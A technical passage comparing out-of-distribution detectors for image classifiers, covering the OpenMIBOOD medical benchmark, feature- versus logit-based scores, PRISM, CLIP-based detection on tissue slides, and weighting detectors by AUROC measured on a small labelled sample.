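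where f_j(x) are the ordinary logits. Suppose α is 2 and the logarithm is 10 for both an ID image with a residual of 3 and an outlier with a residual of 9. Their scores are −4 and 8, so ViM ranks them correctly. But if another outlier has a residual of 6 and makes the classifier so confident that the logarithm is 17, its score is −5, and it looks more ordinary than the ID image.

Both scores need little compute or storage. In the ResNet-50 example with 256 main directions, an engineer can compute the squared residual by centring the vector, then subtracting the squared length of its part along those directions from its total squared length. This takes about half a million multiply-adds and 2 MB of storage. However, the number of directions has to be chosen, and the benchmark used outliers to choose it.

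### Why the multi-layer Mahalanobis result may mislead

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector came first by more than 15 points, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its result may be misleading. It is the only leading detector that uses early layers, which respond to basic properties such as edges and colours. A new scanner or staining method changes these properties across the whole image, and most of the benchmark's outliers differ in both source and content.

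The tissue slides make it possible to separate the two, because the images of two of the other cancers share an institute, scanner and staining procedure with the ID images.

| Tissue images | What changes | Mahalanobis, several layers | Mahalanobis, one layer | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains 1b and 1c | mainly the scanner | 99.2% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Domains 2, 3, 4, 6a and 6b | cancer type and imaging | 99.5% | 65.3% | 55.5% |
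| Domain 5 | cancer type only | 71.5% | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| Domain 7 | cancer type only | 73.8% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

The multi-layer detector identifies images from a new scanner almost perfectly, and the result hardly changes when the type of cancer is also new. When only the cancer type is new, its AUROC is more than 25 points lower. It would then have to flag 84% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the images in domain 5, and 87% of ordinary images to catch the same share in domain 7.

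This is good evidence for the explanation based on imaging differences, though even without those differences the detector had the highest AUROC of all 24 on both domains. Part of that lead may come from tuning, since the pooled tuning images included other slides from the same two domains. Tuning can't explain its success on new scanners or on far-OOD images, where it scored at least 98.5% in every field. A hospital could reasonably use it to detect slides from an unfamiliar laboratory, but couldn't rely on it to detect an unfamiliar tumour.

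Smoke in the surgical images was harder to detect. The multi-layer detector reached 84.4% on heavy smoke but only 45.7% on medium smoke, which is worse than chance. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that medium smoke often lies away from the instruments, while the classifier relies mainly on the regions containing them.

That explains a score near 50%, but not the much lower ones, such as 23.7% for the energy score. The way the benchmark divides the videos probably contributes. All the clear test images come from one operation that is not in the classifier's training data. The smoky test images come from that operation and the four used for training, so many of them show the same patients and surroundings as the training images. They may therefore resemble the training data more than the clear test images do. It is also debatable whether detectors should flag medium smoke at all, since by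 definition the instrument is still clearly visible.

OpenMIBOOD says that the residual score handled medium smoke well and that ViM did worse because it includes the energy score. In its results table, however, ViM did better, with 63.6% against 39.1% for the residual. The two detectors also used different numbers of directions on these images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the energy score.

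### When the classifier is more confident about outliers

The surgical classifier illustrates why confidence scores did so badly. When it predicted the class "Grasper", an instrument for holding tissue, its average confidence was 79.07% on ID images but 94.04% on images of robotic surgery on pigs, which show different instruments. A cut-off of 85% would therefore flag a Grasper prediction of average confidence on the ID images but accept one on the pig surgery images.

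Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of the pig images lay mostly near those of the Grasper class, which the classifier seems to use for instruments that clearly fit no other class. Maximum softmax had an AUROC of 34.6% on these images, so it scored a random pig image as more anomalous than a random ID image only about a third of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 65.4%, but would lower it from 61.7% to 38.3% on Cholec80, another collection of gallbladder operations.

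The feature-based detectors differed sharply on the same images, with AUROCs of 40.9% for nearest neighbours, 94.8% for one-layer Mahalanobis and 95.5% for the residual score. A likely reason is that the pig images are close to the Grasper images overall but differ in directions where the training data barely vary, and the Mahalanobis and residual scores are most sensitive to those directions.

High confidence was also a problem on the far-OOD images of bowel polyps, where the classifier was more confident in the class "No-Instrument" than on ID images. The label is usually correct, because only 10 of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument. The image still comes from the wrong procedure, but a detector based on the classifier has little basis for flagging it. This may be one reason many detectors did worse on far-OOD surgical images than on near-OOD ones. From near-OOD to far-OOD images,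 ViM's AUROC fell from 81.1% to 55.3%, while ODIN's rose from 41.8% to 71.8%, the second-highest far-OOD score in surgery. The tuning used only near-OOD images, so it may also have favoured settings that suit them.

### A different ranking on ImageNet

OpenMIBOOD extends the code of OpenOOD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that supports about 40 detection and training methods on everyday photographs. For ImageNet, OpenOOD's near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. OpenOOD tunes detectors on a separate part of OpenImage-O.

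Gutbrod and colleagues also ran their detectors on this test, using OpenOOD's standard ResNet-50. The table compares average near-OOD AUROC. SCALE, the best detector on ImageNet, enlarges the last features by a factor that depends on how concentrated their values are, then computes the energy score.

| Detector | Information used | Medical images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | features and logits | 80.7% | 72.1% |
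| Mahalanobis, one layer | features | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | features | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | features | 63.9% | 77.0% |
| SCALE | features and logits | 59.7% | 81.4% |
| ODIN | logits | 54.2% | 74.8% |
| Maximum softmax | logits | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy | logits | 48.8% | 76.4% |

The logit-based detectors do much better on ImageNet, while one-layer Mahalanobis falls almost to chance. No detector is best in both columns, and Gutbrod and colleagues consider ViM the closest to a good compromise.

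Gutbrod and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. Medical images vary less, with an average standard deviation in pixel intensity of about 0.15 for the tissue and surgical images, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet. Medical classifiers also tend to have few classes. Both might make the training features more compact, which would help detectors that measure distance from them. They offer this explanation as a starting point for research and did not test it.

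OpenOOD's results on small photographs give some support to the second reason. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar images, and Zhang and colleagues used the same network design for both. On near-OOD images, one-layer Mahalanobis was 3.8 points behind maximum softmax with ten classes (84.2% against 88.0%) and 21.6 points behind with 100 classes (58.7% against 80.3%). But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, so the number of classes may not be the whole cause.

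The choice of outliers seems to explain the tissue results better. Most near-OOD medical images differ from the ID images in both content and source, whereas OpenOOD's near-OOD groups are meant to differ little in source. On the two tissue domains in which only the cancer changes, feature-based detectors lose almost all of their large advantage: one-layer Mahalanobis averages 58.1%, maximum softmax 56.9% and ViM 56.3%. Two domains are limited evidence, but they suggest that the medical ranking depends as much on the choice of outliers as on any property of medical images.

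The ImageNet ranking also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct and ASH, two detectors that limit or remove some activations, were the best on ResNet-50 but did much worse on vision transformers. The ranking can also change when the architecture stays the same and only the weights differ. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports results for a differently trained public ResNet-50, with an average AUROC of 89.8% for one-layer Mahalanobis, 77.9% for maximum softmax and 41.7% for the energy score.

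Their average gives equal weight to near-OOD images, far-OOD images and a third group of digits and clothing, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. But the third group can't explain the difference. On OpenOOD's network, one-layer Mahalanobis scored 55.4% on near-OOD and 74.3% on far-OOD images, so even a perfect score on digits and clothing would raise the average to only 76.6%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested 21 post-hoc detectors on outliers taken from ImageNet's own validation images. The outliers were very hard to detect, and no combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 64.4%. For every network, a Mahalanobis-type score was the best or within 2.3 points of the best, and detectors that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group. The claim that logit-based detectors work better on everyday photographs therefore seems too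 general, although confidence scores still look like a poor choice for medical images.

### Using early layers without tuning on outliers

Krumpl and colleagues also fitted the layer weights of the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector on different outlier sets. Early layers got the most weight for some tissue outliers, middle layers for surgery and late layers for ImageNet. Even SSB-hard and NINCO led to different weights. Engineers therefore can't safely reuse weights fitted on one kind of outlier for another.

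Their own detector, PRISM, avoids the weights by combining the layers before it computes a score:

1. Average the activations at several depths over the image, and scale each resulting vector to length one.
2. Join the vectors into one long vector, and find its 512 main directions of variation on ID training images.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean within those directions, and the squared residual outside them.
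4. Multiply the two numbers to get the detector score.

PRISM uses the same settings everywhere and no outliers. The table gives its AUROC on the three medical fields and ImageNet, again averaged over near-OOD, far-OOD and completely unrelated images.

| Detector | Medical images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers, tuned on outliers | 98.4% | 54.4% |
| PRISM | 94.9% | 90.0% |
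| Mahalanobis++ | 84.1% | 89.9% |
| ViM | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| Maximum softmax | 57.8% | 77.9% |

PRISM keeps most of the multi-layer detector's advantage on medical images and avoids that detector's large drop in performance on ImageNet. Most of the gain comes from including the earlier layers. With the joined features, the residual alone reached 95.7% on medical images, slightly more than the full score, and the distance alone reached 91.4%. On ImageNet the distance did better, with 89.9% against 76.4% for the residual. The product of the two is therefore a safer choice when the kind of outlier is unknown.

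The detector adds little storage and computation. In the ResNet-50 example, the joined vector has 3,840 numbers, and the detector needs about 11 MB of storage and 3 million multiply-adds per image. Krumpl and colleagues measured an increase in running time of less than 1% for batches of at least 16 images.

PRISM may share the weakness of the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector. Krumpl and colleagues report the medical results by category, not by dataset, so they don't show how well PRISM detects a new cancer when the scanner and staining stay the same. On SSB-hard, where the outliers are mainly new in content, PRISM's AUROC was 68.8%, compared with 75.5% for the relative Mahalanobis score.

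### Detectors and tasks outside the benchmark

All 24 detectors in OpenMIBOOD work from a trained classifier. Gutbrod and colleagues did not test VAEs, GANs or nearest neighbours on raw images, so their results compare only post-hoc detectors and can't rank data-only, classifier-only and auxiliary-model detectors against each other. Simple data-only detectors might do well on many of these outliers. Gutbrod and colleagues cite earlier work on three-dimensional scans in which detectors based only on the distribution of image intensities performed about as well as those using deep layers, and they suggest comparing input data directly as a complement to neural networks.

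OpenOOD includes OpenGAN, which uses a GAN's discriminator on the classifier's features. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 53.7% on near-OOD images and 54.6% on far-OOD ones, and the far-OOD result had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across three training runs. On ImageNet-200, it reached 59.8% on near-OOD images and 73.2% on far-OOD ones, well below maximum softmax at 83.3% and 90.1%. OpenOOD has no OpenGAN result on the full ImageNet because the method would have needed substantial changes to work with the models used there. These results cover one design on features from everyday photographs, so they provide little evidence about GANs trained on medical images.

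OpenMIBOOD also covers only classification, a limitation the paper acknowledges. *CURE-OOD* (2026) extends the testing of medical detectors to models that predict cancer patients' survival from CT scans. It confirms that changes in scanners and imaging settings make those predictions less accurate, then compares detectors on the same changes.

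## Choosing a detector for a new domain from a few labelled examples

Detectors ranked differently on ImageNet and on medical images, but the classifiers they used also differed, so the images may not fully explain the change in ranking. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) ran nine detectors on the same unchanged image encoder in both domains. The best detector still changed, and several that did well on photographs did worse than chance on tissue. They then tested whether a small labelled sample from the new domain can show which detectors to trust.

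### Class names as a classifier

The encoder is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch, training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of each image and its paired text, and lowers it for all other image-text combinations.

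CLIP can classify images without training on the task. An engineer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and passes it through CLIP's text encoder once. Each new image then gets the class whose description is most similar to it. On ImageNet, CLIP labelled 76.2% of images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. It was weak on several specialised tasks, including finding tumours in lymph-node tissue.

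Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this classifier into a detector called maximum concept matching. If s_i(x) is the cosine similarity between image x and the description of class i, the detector computes

M(x) = max_i [ exp(s_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x)/τ) ]

and flags the image if M(x) is low. The temperature τ is usually 1. Cosine similarities differ so little that the softmax is then almost linear, as it is in ODIN at a high temperature, and M(x) depends mainly on the gap between the top similarity and the average. Suppose an ID image has similarities of 0.26, 0.16 and 0.15 to three classes, and an outlier has 0.27, 0.25 and 0.24. The outlier has the higher top similarity, but its M(x) is 0.339, compared with 0.357 for the ID image, so concept matching ranks the two correctly.

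Concept matching needs no training images. With 1,000 classes and 512-number vectors, it stores 2 MB and adds about half a million multiply-adds per image. On ImageNet, its AUROC averaged 90.77% over four outlier sets, while the Mahalanobis score on features from the same image encoder reached 73.14%. An engineer who relied on this result would choose concept matching.

### The energy score

Another popular choice is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It uses the classifier's logits f_j(x):

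E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

A higher energy, E(x), means a more unusual input. The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the top logit plus E(x). In-distribution (ID) inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel and the softmax probability loses information. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

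For the cat, dog and truck classifier, the energies are −4.1 for the cat, −4.7 for the picture of a cat and a dog, −1.8 for the random pattern and −8.0 for the aeroplane. A cut-off of −3 accepts both ID pictures and flags the pattern, but accepts the aeroplane. Only the threshold needs tuning. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%.

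### The same encoder on photographs and tissue

Wisell and Sekeh used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data for the photographs. Their ID data for the tissue were five types from NCT-CRC, a collection of colorectal slides: fat, muscle, tumour, normal lining and the connective tissue around tumours. The tissue outliers were three other types from the same collection, so they differed from the ID data in content but not in source. Of two further tests, one used the same tissue types from other scanners and hospitals (CRC-VAL) and the other used stomach tissue (GCHTID). The table gives AUROC values for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

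| Detector | Photographs (iNaturalist outliers) | NCT-CRC | CRC-VAL | GCHTID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 87.9% | 29.9% | 34.9% | 40.5% |
| Energy | 98.5% | 43.6% | 67.7% | 51.4% |
| Concept matching | 97.7% | 31.2% | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1% | 79.6% | 70.8% | 53.5% |

A detector with an AUROC below 50% does worse than chance, because it tends to flag ordinary tissue and accept the outliers. Confidence scores had the same problem on some of the surgical images tested by Gutbrod and colleagues. Reversing the concept-matching score would raise its AUROC on NCT-CRC to 68.8% but lower it to 2.3% on the photographs. An engineer would need labelled outliers to know when to reverse it.

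Wisell and Sekeh attribute the inversion to an encoder that represents tissue poorly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a comparable case from factories, where CLIP-type models capture what an object is better than whether it has a defect. The Mahalanobis score may still work because it compares images with other images and doesn't rely on class names matching the images.

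The ranking on NCT-CRC also reversed with two other encoders. With a larger CLIP model, concept matching scored 52.1% and Mahalanobis 86.3%. With SigLIP, a similar image-text model, they scored 63.3% and 84.8%. Concept matching was therefore a poor choice with all three encoders, but it fell clearly below chance with only one.

### Weighting detectors by measured reliability

The remedy is to measure the detectors on the new domain before trusting them:

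1. Collect a small sample of deployment inputs and label each one ID or OOD.
2. Run every detector on the sample and compute its AUROC, A.
3. Give each detector the weight max(0, 2A − 1), with A as a fraction. A perfect detector gets 1, and any detector at or below chance gets 0.
4. For each new input, convert every detector's score to a position between 0 and 1, the share of ID images in the sample with a lower score.
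5. Average the positions using the weights, and use the result as the detector score.

Suppose three detectors have AUROCs of 80%, 65% and 30% on the labelled sample.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | | |
| Positions of an outlier | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Positions of an ID image | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

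The plain average ranks the ID image as slightly more anomalous, because the inverted detector's scores offset those of the two sound detectors. The weighted average is (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80)/0.9 = 0.90 for the outlier and 0.45 for the ID image, so it ranks them correctly.

SABRE adds three language-model agents to this calculation. The first chooses which detector to run next, up to three per image. The second summarises the results so far, and the third supplies the weights and advice based on past mistakes. The available detectors are the four above, a variant of concept matching, and four new ones that combine a distance in feature space with a caption of the image. These are the results on NCT-CRC.

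| Method | AUROC | Detectors run per image |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, plain average | 68.6% | 9 |
| All nine, weighted | 78.7% | 9 |
| Random choice, weighted | 76.6% | 2.3 |
| Language-model agents, weighted | 76.3% | 2.6 |
| Best single detector | 79.9% | 1 |

The weights account for the improvement, and choosing detectors at random worked just as well as using the agents' choices. Without the weights, the first two agents together reached only 51.8%, well below a plain average of the whole pool, because they often chose inverted detectors. Even in the full system, about 43% of their choices were detectors with a weight of zero, which can't affect the score.

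The agents also need a lot of compute. The one that chooses detectors has 8 billion parameters, so each input or output token takes about 8 billion multiply-adds, twice as many as ResNet-50 needs for an image. Four of the nine detectors need only the image vector that CLIP has already computed, so skipping any of these four saves very little compute.

A simpler option is to run only the detector with the highest AUROC on the labelled sample. The five distance-based detectors scored between 75.1% and 79.6% on NCT-CRC, so any of them would have done about as well as SABRE.

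### How many labels are enough

Using more than 50 labelled examples did not improve SABRE's AUROC on NCT-CRC. It was 78.1% with 50 examples, 76.1% with 100, 76.3% with 150, 72.0% with 200 and 75.7% with 250. The variation is probably mostly noise.

Fifty labelled examples is a plausible number for this purpose. If half are outliers, the standard error of a measured AUROC is about 6 points when the true value is 80%, and 7 or 8 points when it is 31%. Fifty examples can therefore separate a sound detector from a badly inverted one, but can't reliably separate detectors at 78% and 80%. A detector with a true AUROC of 44%, like the energy score on NCT-CRC, would appear better than chance about one time in five, although its weight would usually be small.

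The final test was small too, with 250 ID images and 250 outliers. Each result has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between the weighted pool and the best single detector may be due to chance.

Collecting 50 labelled examples can require checking far more than 50 inputs. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, someone would have to check about 25,000 inputs to find 25 outliers. A hospital could deliberately collect likely mistakes instead, but the weights would then reflect its guesses about what will go wrong.

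The labelled outliers in this test also came from the same three tissue types as the test outliers, a favourable arrangement that Shafaei and colleagues criticised. Fitting one weight per detector leaves less room for overfitting than fitting the detectors they tested, but a change of source can still make the weights wrong. The energy score would get a weight of zero on NCT-CRC, yet it was only three points behind Mahalanobis on the same tissue types from other scanners. On the stomach tissue, no detector in the pool exceeded 54.2% with this encoder, so no choice of weights could have helped much.

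### Medical encoders and the wording of the classes

An encoder trained on medical images raises the scores, but the choice of detector still matters. With BiomedCLIP, which is trained on biomedical images and captions, SABRE reached 92.5% on NCT-CRC and the best single detector reached 93.6%. On the stomach tissue, the energy score reached 75.6% and Mahalanobis only 59.2%, so always using Mahalanobis on tissue would have failed there.

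*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tests BiomedCLIP and another medical encoder, UniMedCLIP, on OpenMIBOOD's tissue slides and other medical images. Its Mahalanobis score fits one Gaussian to all the ID images, without class labels. The paper's own detector, also called CLASP, adds the image's similarity to each text description at several layers of the encoder, then applies the same distance. The table gives AUROC values. For the chest X-rays, CLASP used eight descriptions.

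| Encoder and outliers | Concept matching | Mahalanobis | CLASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, near-OOD tissue | 47.25% | 80.48% | 87.54% |
| BiomedCLIP, near-OOD tissue | 40.08% | 72.97% | 70.63% |
| UniMedCLIP, unseen chest findings | 54.18% | 62.00% | 65.40% |
| BiomedCLIP, unseen chest findings | 57.05% | 53.16% | 56.75% |
| UniMedCLIP, brain tumours | 38.90% | 51.60% | 99.97% |

Concept matching also failed on the tissue data, which came from a different collection. Mahalanobis did much better there but was close to chance on the brain scans with the same encoder. CLASP needs no outliers and was the strongest overall, though it detected unseen chest findings poorly. As in OpenMIBOOD, the tumour scans came from a different collection than the healthy ones, which may partly explain CLASP's near-perfect result.

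The class descriptions are another setting to tune. With UniMedCLIP and adult chest X-rays as ID data, concept matching detected children's X-rays with an AUROC of 46.76% using two descriptions and 78.43% using eight. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added clinical detail to the descriptions, such as the appearance of lesions. For an eye model, this raised concept matching's AUROC from 42.4% to 87.7% on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, but for UniMedCLIP it lowered the AUROC from 62.9% to 35.1% on everyday photographs. An engineer should therefore test each set of descriptions on the labelled sample as if it were a separate detector.

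Labelled ID images can also improve the model itself. Ju and colleagues used 50 per class to fine-tune the eye model's prompts, which raised its AUROC on unseen diseases from 53.9% to 70.3%. *COOkeD* (2025) combines CLIP with a classifier trained on the ID data and reports a smaller gap between near-OOD and far-OOD detection. Neither approach requires outliers, but without some, an engineer can't check whether the detector's scores are inverted.

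### Choosing with few or no outliers

A detector's average performance on past domains is a poor substitute for testing it on labelled examples from the new one. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across seventeen domains and found that Mahalanobis had the lowest average error, but its error on ImageNet reached 96%. NegLabel, which compares images with the names of both the ID classes and things outside them, had the lowest worst-case error but did badly on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. *M3OOD* (2025) trains a model on past results to predict which detector will do best on a new dataset. This needs no new labels, but the prediction is likely to be least reliable in a domain unlike those the model was trained on.

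Letting a detector adapt to unlabelled inputs is riskier. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studied detectors that add the most unusual inputs to a store of presumed outliers. When a batch contains no outliers, the detector stores unusual ID inputs and learns to reject others like them. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, adaptation lowered AUROC by 16.3 points. In the same study, thresholds set on training data produced 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended. For a system with 9,990 ID inputs a day and a target of 5%, that means about 970 false alarms instead of 500. The ID inputs in a labelled deployment sample can help correct the threshold, even if the sample contains too few outliers to rank the detectors.

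Adversarial examples made from ID images can also stand in for outliers. Mondal and colleagues found that they can be as useful as held-out classes for choosing k in nearest-neighbour detection. In the iNaturalist test described earlier, tuning with adversarial examples gave an AUROC of 86.37%, slightly higher than with held-out classes, and required no retraining. This advantage was not consistent across detectors and networks, and choosing a setting within one detector is easier than choosing between detectors.

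Using held-out classes takes much less computation with a frozen encoder such as CLIP, because its training didn't depend on the engineer's list of classes. The engineer can remove a class's description and training images, recompute the class means and treat that class as the outliers without retraining the encoder. A hospital with eight labelled tissue types could compare detectors this way before deployment. The outliers in the NCT-CRC test were also held-out tissue types. The test therefore shows that such a comparison can expose an inverted score, but not that the detector that does best will also detect a new stain or a slide from the wrong organ.
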